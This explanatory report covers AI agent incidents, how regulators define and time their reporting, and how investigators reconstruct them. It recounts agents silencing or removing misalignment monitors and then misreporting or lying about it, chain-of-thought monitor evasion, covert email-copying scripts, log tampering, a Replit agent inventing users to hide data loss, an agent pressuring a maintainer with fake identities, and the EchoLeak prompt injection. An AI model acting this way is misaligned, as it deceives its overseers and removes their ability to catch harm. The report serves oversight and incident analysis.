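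OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors "under adversarial conditions". It said it based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, which suggested to OpenAI that the risk was mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

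The cause of the decline is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts were concerned about a more efficient design in Astra that leaves part of the model's reasoning unexpressed in natural language. The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident the design didn't cause the decline and links it to the model's growing ability to do tasks without first putting its reasoning into words. If OpenAI is right, returning to an older design wouldn't solve the problem, because the decline would come with greater ability.

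Better behaviour may or may not make up for weaker monitoring. What matters is

undetected misbehaviour = rate of misbehaviour × share the monitor misses.

If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but the monitor misses three times as large a share of the misbehaviour, undetected misbehaviour rises by 50%. OpenAI's statement gives the direction of both changes but not the figures needed for this calculation in ordinary use.

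A company can rely less on readable reasoning by monitoring the effects of an agent's actions. The storage service records that "old" has moved whether or not the agent explained why, and software can check that another copy exists. This works for losses the company has thought of, but less well for spotting an agent that is preparing to do something nobody has anticipated, because the agent's reasoning may be the only early sign.

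### Agents that weakened monitoring code

Monitoring is software, so coding agents can alter it. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened monitoring during routine programming work earlier that month. Help Net Security gives the fullest account.

In the first case, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post anything there while searching. The program the agent was working on included a misalignment monitor, which stalled. The agent first decided that the ban on messages didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the sub-agent to turn the alerts off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received an alert, and the agent told the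 researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to copy a feature from a reference version of some code. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor, but when Astra passed the job to a sub-agent, it said only to keep the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, which had no monitor. The sub-agent removed the monitor and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. Astra reported the work as finished without mentioning this, and when the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

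The second agent, Astra, removed monitoring "from the user's code", according to the OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The agent itself apparently remained supervised. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* explains that the monitoring of Codex runs in the service that processes the model's requests, beyond the agent's reach. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives less detail and says the agent removed "its own monitor", which would mean that it had escaped supervision. The danger was that the edited programs would later run other AI models without working supervision. OpenAI had already seen several agents, which it was still monitoring, launch new deployments with monitoring turned off.

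The cases also show that a severity scale can be too lenient. OpenAI rated neither case P0, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The US agencies' practices, published four days before the disclosure, call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. A change to monitoring code may do no harm by itself, but it can hide every later failure of the program, which is a good reason to base its severity rating on the harm it could allow.

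OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to avoid it and find reasons for doing so. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare paired test cases, rerun the agents from the same point to see how they continue, and examine the models' internal activity. It would also be useful to compare how often agents delete a monitor with how often they delete some other component that the reference code lacks. If they delete both equally often, they are probably copying the code too literally, whereas deleting the monitor more often would suggest they are avoiding oversight.

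In the meantime, OpenAI has instructed Auto-review, a reviewing model that all its internal Codex work must use, to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. This works only if the model recognises the attempt. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work that agents launch, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet the requirement. This would also stop a program that lost its monitor by accident, provided that the agents can't edit the software that enforces the rule.

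## What counts as an incident

OpenAI reported no harm from the two cases in which its agents weakened monitoring code. A safety team would want to know about them anyway, but a regulator who counted only injuries and losses would record nothing. There are five competing tests for an incident, and the storage agent could meet each of them in a different way:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm occurred | The agent deletes a contract, and no other copy exists |
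| Harm could have occurred | The agent moves payroll's folder, and an engineer restores it the day before payday |
| The agent left its authorised scope | The company tells it to tidy one team's folders, and it also tidies another team's |
| A security boundary failed | The agent finds a password in an old backup and logs in to the customer database |
| A behaviour rate exceeded a limit | The agent moves needed folders in 3% of runs, and the company's limit is 1% |

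Tests based on harm and tests based on breached boundaries often give different results. An agent can destroy data by running a permitted command on the wrong folder, without breaching any boundary. It may also leave its scope by looking through a colleague's machine, yet harm nobody.

### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates harm that happened from harm that could happen. Its definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

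- injury to people or harm to their health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

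Harm to property includes financial loss, so the storage agent causes an incident whenever it loses a file and the loss costs the company any money. Perset and Aranda define a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means.

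### The EU's definition

The EU's AI Act has a similar definition, but it covers only serious incidents. Under point 49 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of part of the Act, an AI system's "malfunctioning", or an incident involving the system, is serious if it leads to one of four outcomes, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
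- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The wording produces some odd results. If an agent cut off a region's electricity for a day and engineers then restored it, the disruption might not count as irreversible, though any resulting deaths would count. The fundamental-rights item, unlike the OECD's version, doesn't require the infringement to be serious, so a minor breach of data protection law could qualify.

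The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The European Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, treats the permanence of damage as one factor in whether harm to property is serious, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The loss of a folder that the storage company can restore from quarantine would then be less likely to count as serious harm than a permanent loss.

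The duty to report these incidents falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't cover the storage agent. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty depends on harm, not on whether someone has compromised the system. If an attacker took control of a high-risk agent, the provider wouldn't have to report it under this rule until one of the four outcomes followed.

A separate duty applies to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers who sign it can meet this duty. The code keeps the Act's definition of a serious incident but also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which that definition doesn't mention. Examples of such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights (the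 numbers that determine how it behaves) out of secure storage.

This effectively adds a security-boundary test to a definition that otherwise requires harm. It also creates an ambiguity. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a developer could argue that a breach without one of the four outcomes isn't a serious incident.

### California and New York

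California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of frontier models, and they define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. In the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, any of the following qualifies:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
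- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. In New York, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

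The thresholds are very high. A cyberattack that an agent carried out by itself could cause $900 million in damage without counting as a critical safety incident, as long as nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer. Only the deception item doesn't require harm.

New York's act doesn't define loss of control. According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel has described it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. If an agent met that description for days without causing an injury, the loss of control would not be reportable by itself.

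### Deadlines

The OECD's definitions carry no duty to report. The deadlines under the other rules are:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 days for a death, 15 days for the rest |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm |
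| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU deadlines are upper limits, counted from when the company learns of the incident or of its model's involvement. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and may send an incomplete report first. Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it will probably lead to few reports until the delayed requirements for high-risk systems take effect.

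Signatories of the code must also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422*, the 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one did. A developer could therefore delay the start of New York's period by investigating slowly, but only until it has those facts.

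### One run in 200

Suppose the storage company has 200 branch offices with identical file stores. It runs the storage agent once in each office, with the same instruction and permission to delete files. In 199 offices, the agent deletes only expired backups, but in the other it deletes a folder that several teams share. The incident could be that one run, or the agent's 0.5% chance of deleting the folder, which is present in all 200 runs.

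This distinction matters less with most conventional software. A bug that deletes a folder will usually do so again under the same conditions, so engineers who find the cause of one deletion know what to expect elsewhere. The storage agent, however, had the same instruction and files in every office, and only chance determined which office lost its folder.

The run that lost the folder is easier to report because it has a date, a victim and a loss, and nobody needs to estimate a probability to know that it happened. But restoring the folder doesn't make the next run safer. If the company runs the agent in every office each night, it should expect to lose about one shared folder a night, usually in a different office each time.

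Counting only harmful runs also makes the record depend on luck. The chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate completes 200 runs without a deletion is

(1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 37%.

More than a third of companies using this agent would therefore have nothing to report after 200 runs, although their agent is just as dangerous as everyone else's.

The definitions treat the two possibilities differently:

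| Definition | The deletion in one office | The tendency in all 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | An incident | A hazard |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident only if the harm is serious | Not an incident by itself |
| EU code | A serious incident only if the harm is serious | A source of risk to assess, and a pattern to include in any incident report |
| California and New York | Not an incident | Not an incident |
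| Authorised scope | An incident if the instruction didn't permit it | Not an incident by itself |
| Behaviour rate | Evidence about the rate | An incident if the rate is above the limit |

The OECD's definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events, so a hazard can exist even if nothing has happened yet. But the circumstance need only be one that could "plausibly" lead to an incident, and the definition sets no minimum probability. A one-in-a-million tendency to delete shared folders could count, and so could almost any agent with permission to delete files.

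Under the AI Act, a malfunction counts only once it has led to one of the listed outcomes, although "malfunctioning" could be read as referring to the tendency. The Act's rule on widespread infringements comes closer to making a pattern reportable. These infringements include unlawful practices with common features that the same operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. The practice must already be happening, so a tendency that hasn't yet shown itself wouldn't qualify.

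The EU code lists "lack of performance reliability" among the propensities that can lead to systemic risk. A developer would therefore consider this propensity when assessing its model, but wouldn't have to file an incident report because of it.

Whether an incident is a single run or a tendency shared across runs can decide whether a catastrophe threshold applies. Suppose a model tends to break into other companies' systems, and 1,000 separate runs cause $2 million of damage each. New York's act sets its threshold at more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident". The $2 billion total exceeds that if the shared tendency makes the runs one incident, but no run comes close on its own. The act has no rule for grouping runs into incidents.

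### Setting a limit on a rate

A limit on the behaviour rate would apply to the tendency directly, but the company can only estimate that rate. For example, one deletion in 200 independent runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.8%, by the Wilson formula.

Suppose the company's limit is 0.1%. An agent exactly at the limit would delete at least one shared folder in 200 runs with probability

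1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 18%.

One deletion is therefore weak evidence that the agent is over the limit. Two or more would be much stronger evidence, because an agent within the limit would make that many less than 2% of the time. The company has to decide beforehand how many deletions count as a breach, but it shouldn't wait for a breach before restoring the first folder.

As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, security teams often catalogue a flaw in a program under a unique identifier, separately from the attacks that exploit it. The storage company could similarly keep one record for the tendency and one for each deletion, and link them. It would close a deletion's record after restoring the folder, but keep the tendency's record open until it had changed the agent or its permissions and tested the result.

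The comparison is limited because a flaw in a program usually has a location in the code and a patch that removes it, whereas the agent's tendency depends on the combination of model, instruction and folders. The record would have to state all three, because another company's agent might behave differently. Pustozerova and colleagues include how to tell whether an incident will generalise among the open research questions.

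### Near misses

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The OECD's definition is broader and includes events that could have led to an incident of any severity. The code's signatories must include relevant patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses, in their serious incident reports, so this rule doesn't require them to report near misses if no serious incident occurs.

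Near misses are useful because there are usually more of them. Suppose that in 12 of the 200 offices the agent put the shared folder on its deletion list and then took it off. The plausible range for the rate of near misses is about 3.5% to 10%. The upper end is about three times the lower, compared with about thirty times for the single deletion. If the company changes the agent's instructions, it will be able to detect a drop in near misses much sooner than a drop in deletions.

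This works only if near misses and deletions have similar causes. A new instruction might stop the agent from listing shared folders but not from mistaking a shared folder for a private one. The number of near misses would then fall while the deletions continued.

It is also hard to say how close to harm an event must come to count as an incident. An agent that writes a delete command, then decides not to run it, has come closer than one that only opens the folder. The company could measure this by restarting the agent many times from the moment before that decision. If 30 of 100 restarts end in a deletion, the original run came much closer to harm than if none do.

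### Five real cases

Replit's agent deleted an investor's records, which harmed his property, so the OECD would count the case as an incident. He reportedly recovered the data, so the harm is less likely to count as serious under EU law. The agent also invented users to hide the damage. The American laws would not count this deception, because the agent deceived a user and those laws cover only a model's deception of its developer.

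The breach of Hugging Face meets more of the tests. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. In its technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Intent isn't part of the OECD's or the EU's definition, though it may affect how OpenAI should fix the problem.

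If the code applies, OpenAI had five days to report the breach after learning that its model was involved. Counting from 19 July, the report would have been due on 24 July, eleven days after the breach ended. Because the five days start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement, a developer that is slow to notice can report late and still meet the deadline.

Nobody appears to have been hurt, so California's law would apply only through its item on deception. Some agents' attempts to tamper with their own activity records could count as subverting OpenAI's monitoring. The agents made these attempts during an evaluation, but it tested hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception. The item would then apply if the attempts demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

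In a case at Meta, the harm came about through a person acting on an agent's advice. Futurism, citing reports by The Information and The Verge, describes an engineer who asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

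A Meta spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The employee could have checked the advice, but the OECD and the EU both include harm that an AI system causes indirectly, so the employee's role doesn't rule out an incident. The exposure counts as one if it was itself a harm, such as a breach of data protection law. The agent had also exceeded its authorised scope by posting without approval, before anyone acted on its answer.

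On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had, after a reset of its context (the text the model has available to work from), written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so they had no effect on the outside world. The case fits the OECD's definition of a hazard because running them could have exposed private correspondence. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by the Hindustan Times, the behaviour might come from training models to resist prompt injections, though OpenAI was uncertain.

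In the fifth case, agents set up a lasting message channel without approval. According to a security vendor's comment in Global Security Mag, the company first classed this as misalignment, not as a security incident, so it became public only when researchers published their findings. The description matches the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board, but the comment is second-hand and comes from a vendor that sells security products.

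The same event can be labelled both misalignment, which describes why the agents acted as they did, and a security incident, which describes the boundary they crossed. Pustozerova and colleagues draw a related distinction between safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, and security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. An agent that misuses someone else's website doesn't fit well into a security process designed for human attackers. If the label determines which team responds and whether anyone outside hears about the incident, a company should be able to apply both.

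The table below gives plausible readings of the definitions, not official rulings, and ignores whether each law applied to the company at the time:

| Case | OECD | EU AI Act's definition | EU code's deadline | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Incident | Probably not serious | Probably none | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Incident | Arguable | 5 days | Arguable, because of deception |
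| Meta data exposure | Incident if it breached data protection law, otherwise a hazard | Serious incident if it breached EU data protection law | 15 days if it was a serious incident | No |
| Email-copying scripts | Hazard | No | None | No |
| Unapproved message channel | Hazard, or an incident if it damaged the website | Probably not | Probably none | Arguable if the agents deceived their developer |

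All five cases count at least as hazards under the OECD's definitions, but none clearly qualifies as an incident under California or New York law. Article 73 would probably not require reporting any of them, since none clearly involved a high-risk system.

### Severity scales

The OECD's terms also rank events by severity. An event that causes harm can be an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, which is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. An event that could cause harm can be a hazard or a serious hazard. One event can be both an incident and a hazard. If an agent deletes a shared folder that the company restores within hours, the deletion is a minor incident, but it may also be a serious hazard if the same agent works on the only copy of a hospital's records.

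Companies' severity scales often combine actual and potential harm in one number. Meta rated its data exposure SEV1, its second-highest level, although it found no misuse of the data, which suggests it considered what people could have done during the two hours the data was exposed. OpenAI rated some of its long-running model's failed attempts as low severity, including an attempt to shut down every process it could on a machine. Anyone comparing the two companies' figures would need to know how each treats potential harm.

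An OECD article on the definitions, *Name it to tame it*, includes reversibility and the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm. For an agent, the behaviour rate measures the potential to recur. The storage company could record four things about each event:

| Event | Actual harm | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a shared folder, and staff restore it | A morning's work | Loss of the only copy | Yes, this time | 0.5% of runs |
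| Agent lists a shared folder for deletion, then removes it from the list | None | Loss of the only copy | Not applicable | 6% of runs |
| Agent emails a confidential file to a stranger | One person's privacy | Exposure of every customer | No | Unknown, seen once |

The worst plausible harm should determine how quickly people respond, because they won't know the actual harm until they investigate. For legal reports, actual harm usually matters more. The company needs to keep the two separate so that an event with no immediate damage doesn't automatically get the lowest priority.

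### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition gives early warning. Deaths and billion-dollar losses are rare, so a regulator who waits for them will learn about dangerous tendencies late. The email-copying scripts revealed a problem before anyone was harmed, so a definition that required harm would have excluded them. Mowshowitz proposes a still broader definition that counts attempts stopped by a safeguard.

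The obvious drawback is the number of incidents. If the company with sixty agents in the earlier example treated every action its classifier blocked as an attempt to leave the authorised scope, it would record more than 4,000 incidents a day, only 2% of them real. Staff would soon stop reading the records.

Incident counts are harder to compare across companies when the definition of an incident is broad. Suppose two companies' agents each act outside their permitted scope 100 times a month. The company with a good monitor finds 80 of these cases and the company with a poor one finds 20, so the more careful company looks four times worse. A narrow definition that requires a death or a large loss reduces this problem, because such events are harder to miss and leave less room for interpretation. It loses some of this advantage if it uses vague terms such as "serious harm to property".

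Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may also under-report incidents for fear of exposing trade secrets. New York's act reduces this fear by exempting incident reports from public disclosure. It also lets the state seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Fines work best when the duty is clear, and it is hard for a developer to tell whether it has broken a rule to report everything that "could plausibly" cause harm.

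European aviation has a way to combine the two approaches. Pustozerova and colleagues describe rules that use both mandatory and voluntary reporting, require identifying details to be removed, and generally avoid punishing people who report. AI regulators could similarly require prompt reports of serious harm and of breaches of other organisations' systems, and collect near misses and minor scope violations in regular summaries. The summaries would be harder to compare between companies, but a company could still follow its own trend if its monitoring stayed the same.

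The EU code has parts of this system, but it covers near misses only when they appear in a report of a serious incident. California and New York cover little beyond the most extreme events. Their deception item is a useful exception because one event counts as evidence of a wider risk, but the developer has to decide whether the increase in risk is "material" before reporting it.

The company could count every permanent loss of a needed file, and every access to a system outside the storage agent's scope, as an incident. When staff restore a needed folder from quarantine, it could log a near miss. If the same kind of near miss happened in more than 1% of runs, the company would open a record for the tendency and suspend the agent until someone found the cause.

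## Investigating and counting incidents

If the storage agent deletes a shared folder in one of the company's 200 branch offices, staff can restore the folder in a morning. Finding out why the agent deleted it and how often it would do so again takes longer, and both require records that the company must start keeping before the run.

### Reconstructing the run

An investigator first preserves the evidence by stopping the automatic deletion of logs, copying the agent's memory and taking a snapshot of the file store before the next run changes it.

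Investigators next build a timeline from at least two sources. The agent's record contains the instruction, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call and result, while the storage service's log lists what happened to the files. Suppose the agent's record shows a delete command at 02:13:58, and the service's log shows that a colleague saved a new file in the folder at 02:14:02 and that the folder disappeared at 02:14:07. If the two clocks agree, the agent gave the command before the new file existed. If the service's clock is nine seconds ahead of the agent's, the file was already there, and the agent could have found it by checking the folder again. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks, delays and mismatched data among the problems of investigating agents that run on several machines.

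They also warn that logs can record events at too low a level to be useful. A browser agent's log may show only the coordinates of a click, when the investigator needs to know that the agent clicked "approve".

The investigator works backwards from the deletion through the agent's choices. If the agent marked the folder as unused at step 12 and deleted it at step 40, the investigator checks what the agent had read by step 12 and whether anything it read afterwards should have changed the plan.

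### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for finding the causes of incidents. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a crew's error back to the conditions and management decisions that made the error likely. The framework has three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, and cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" without assuming that agents think as people do.

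For the shared folder, the framework might produce these hypotheses:

| Group | Where to look | Possible explanation | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system instructions, harness | The harness cut off long listings, so the model never received the line marking the folder as shared | System instructions, logs of each component, list of recent changes |
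| Contextual factors | Task, tools, information | "Free some space" did not exclude shared folders | User's request, material the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | The agent took "shared" to mean that other copies existed | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

The written reasoning and the actions can also provide evidence about the other two groups. The user's request and the tools' documentation mainly help with contextual causes, so a customer who has only these two sources can't tell whether the harness or the model was at fault.

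The four kinds of cognitive error need different fixes. An agent that overlooked the word "shared" may need shorter listings, and one that misunderstood it may need a clearer label. A clearer label won't help an agent that understood that several teams used the folder but gave priority to freeing space. An agent that chose the right folder but mistyped its path needs a check on the path.

Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last step in a causal sequence that starts with system and contextual factors. An investigation that ends with "the model misunderstood" therefore stops too early, because the company still has to find out what made the misunderstanding likely.

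The worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Based on public information, the system factor was that Copilot's filters caught neither the malicious email nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To tell which, an investigator would need the model's inputs and reasoning, which are not public.

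Even a model's written reasoning may not show what caused an incident, since that reasoning does not always reflect what produced the model's actions. Ezell and colleagues accept that knowledge of how agents fail is still limited, and EchoLeak is their only full example. It would be useful to know whether two investigators with the same records would identify the same causes.

### Memory, delegation and autonomy

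If somebody may have attacked the agent, the investigator needs more records than Ezell and colleagues list. Pustozerova and colleagues, whose paper draws on 23 experts, add several kinds.

Investigators need a history of everything the agent has read from and written to its memory. An attacker could plant a note in March claiming that shared folders are duplicates, and the agent might not act on it until May. Nothing in the May run would look like an attack. The history should therefore show when each note appeared and where it came from, and the agent should not be able to alter the history.

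The record should also show the chain of delegation, from the person who started the job to the agent that carried out the action, because an instruction can change along the way. In one of OpenAI's October cases, an order never to disable a monitor reached a sub-agent as advice to keep it "as appropriate". The record should show whose identity each tool call used, too. If a sub-agent deleted the folder with an engineer's login, the storage service's log may name only the engineer.

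Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the autonomy an agent has by design from the autonomy it exercised during the incident. For example, a company's documents may require a person to approve every deletion, while the engineer on duty has written a rule that approves them all automatically. An investigator who relied on the documents would blame a careless approver, when nobody saw the request. Similarly, the tools an agent could use may differ from those it did use.

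The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep them for at least six months. The Act does not specify that logs must record tool calls, memory changes or delegation, so a company could comply and still lack the evidence it needs to investigate an incident. Six months may also be too short for an attack that someone prepares gradually.

### Full logs and private data

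Storing the text of an agent's runs costs little. If a company's sixty agents together take a million actions a day, at 500 tokens per action, they produce 500 million tokens a day, or roughly two gigabytes of text. Six months of that would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Screenshots and snapshots of whole file stores take far more space, but privacy is still a harder problem than cost.

The storage agent's log may contain employees' names, salaries from a payroll file and the password the agent found in an old backup. A complete log is therefore worth stealing. It may also contain personal data that the company must by law minimise, or customers' secrets that it has promised not to keep.

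Ezell and colleagues propose separating what a company reports from what it retains. An incident report would contain a redacted log, the exact version of the model and system, settings such as temperature, and a description of the tools. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers, and show them to investigators on request. It would delete these records after a default period unless an investigation was under way, and keep them longer for riskier work, such as agents that make purchases.

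Investigating an incident depends on someone having the right to see the logs that were kept. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents in which its models reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks. It lets METR check the company's account without every transcript being published, but the company had to consent. Some customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing, so an investigator may have no log to request.

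Reporting incidents can also create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident so that the victim has to disclose confidential details. Regulators could publish only totals, but a rare combination of categories can still identify a company. If only one hospital in a country uses a certain agent, a count of "one incident, hospital, medication orders" would probably identify it. Broader categories would protect the hospital better, but other hospitals would learn less from the incident.

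### When a replay doesn't reproduce the event

With a full log, the investigator can try to replay the incident, for example by giving the model the recorded tool results in their original order. This works only while the agent makes the same calls. If it opens a different folder, there is no recorded result to return, so the investigator needs a working copy of the file store as it was that night. The replay also needs the same model version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

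Even a perfect copy may not reproduce the deletion, because the agent's choices vary between runs. If the agent deletes the folder in 0.5% of runs, there is about a 95% chance that ten replays will show no deletion, so ten clean replays are almost no evidence that the problem has gone. The investigator would need about 600 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the deletion at least once.

It makes more sense to replay the task many times and report how often the incident recurs, with a confidence interval. One deletion in 200 runs gives an estimate of 0.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.09% to 2.8%. Ten deletions in 2,000 runs would give the same estimate with an interval of 0.27% to 0.92%. A company with a limit of 1% could accept the agent on the second result but not on the first.

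An investigator can avoid repeating a long run in full by restarting from a saved point shortly before the event. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic did this after Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during a test. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

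That 83% applies only to runs that have already reached the chosen point:

P(attack) = P(run reaches the point) × P(attack from that point),

if the attack can happen no other way. If one run in ten gets there, the rate for whole runs is about 8%. Restarting from several points can also show where things went wrong. If the storage agent deletes the folder in 2% of restarts from step 11 and 60% of restarts from step 13, the investigator should look closely at step 12.

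An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing one detail at the restart point, such as by adding "three teams use this folder" to the listing. If deletions then fall from 30 in 100 restarts to 10 in 100, the reduction is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 31, so the missing information probably mattered.

### Testing an agent's excuse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method on the same Mythos 5 attack. During the original test, the model had often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. Taken at face value, this reasoning shows that the model misunderstood its situation, and better information should have corrected the mistake.

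*UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express) describes an experiment in which AISI gave the model a standard summary of the run so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would cause harm. The attack rate did not fall when researchers edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people, and that other developers' models showed similar results.

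In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this looks more like an error of decision-making than of understanding. A company that relied on the model's written reasoning would have made the warning clearer, and the attacks would probably have continued.

However, the replays took place in a simulation, so the targets were in fact simulated. A model that recognised this could reasonably disregard the edited summary. The model's own answers about harm count against that explanation, although a model's answers don't reliably show why it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, mentioning a simulation could excuse almost any behaviour in a test.

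### Nineteen actions in ten runs

UK AISI also published the number of runs behind this incident, which few organisations do. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

The worst sequence was the attack on the open-source project. The agent proposed a malicious code change, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

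Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected Mythos 5 runs as nine, which makes it possible to calculate rates by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
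| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, which overstates the share of runs that went wrong because most of the actions came from one long sequence by one agent. The overall rate of 8.2% isn't very informative either, since it depends on how many of the runs used Mythos 5. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, and an agent as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without it.

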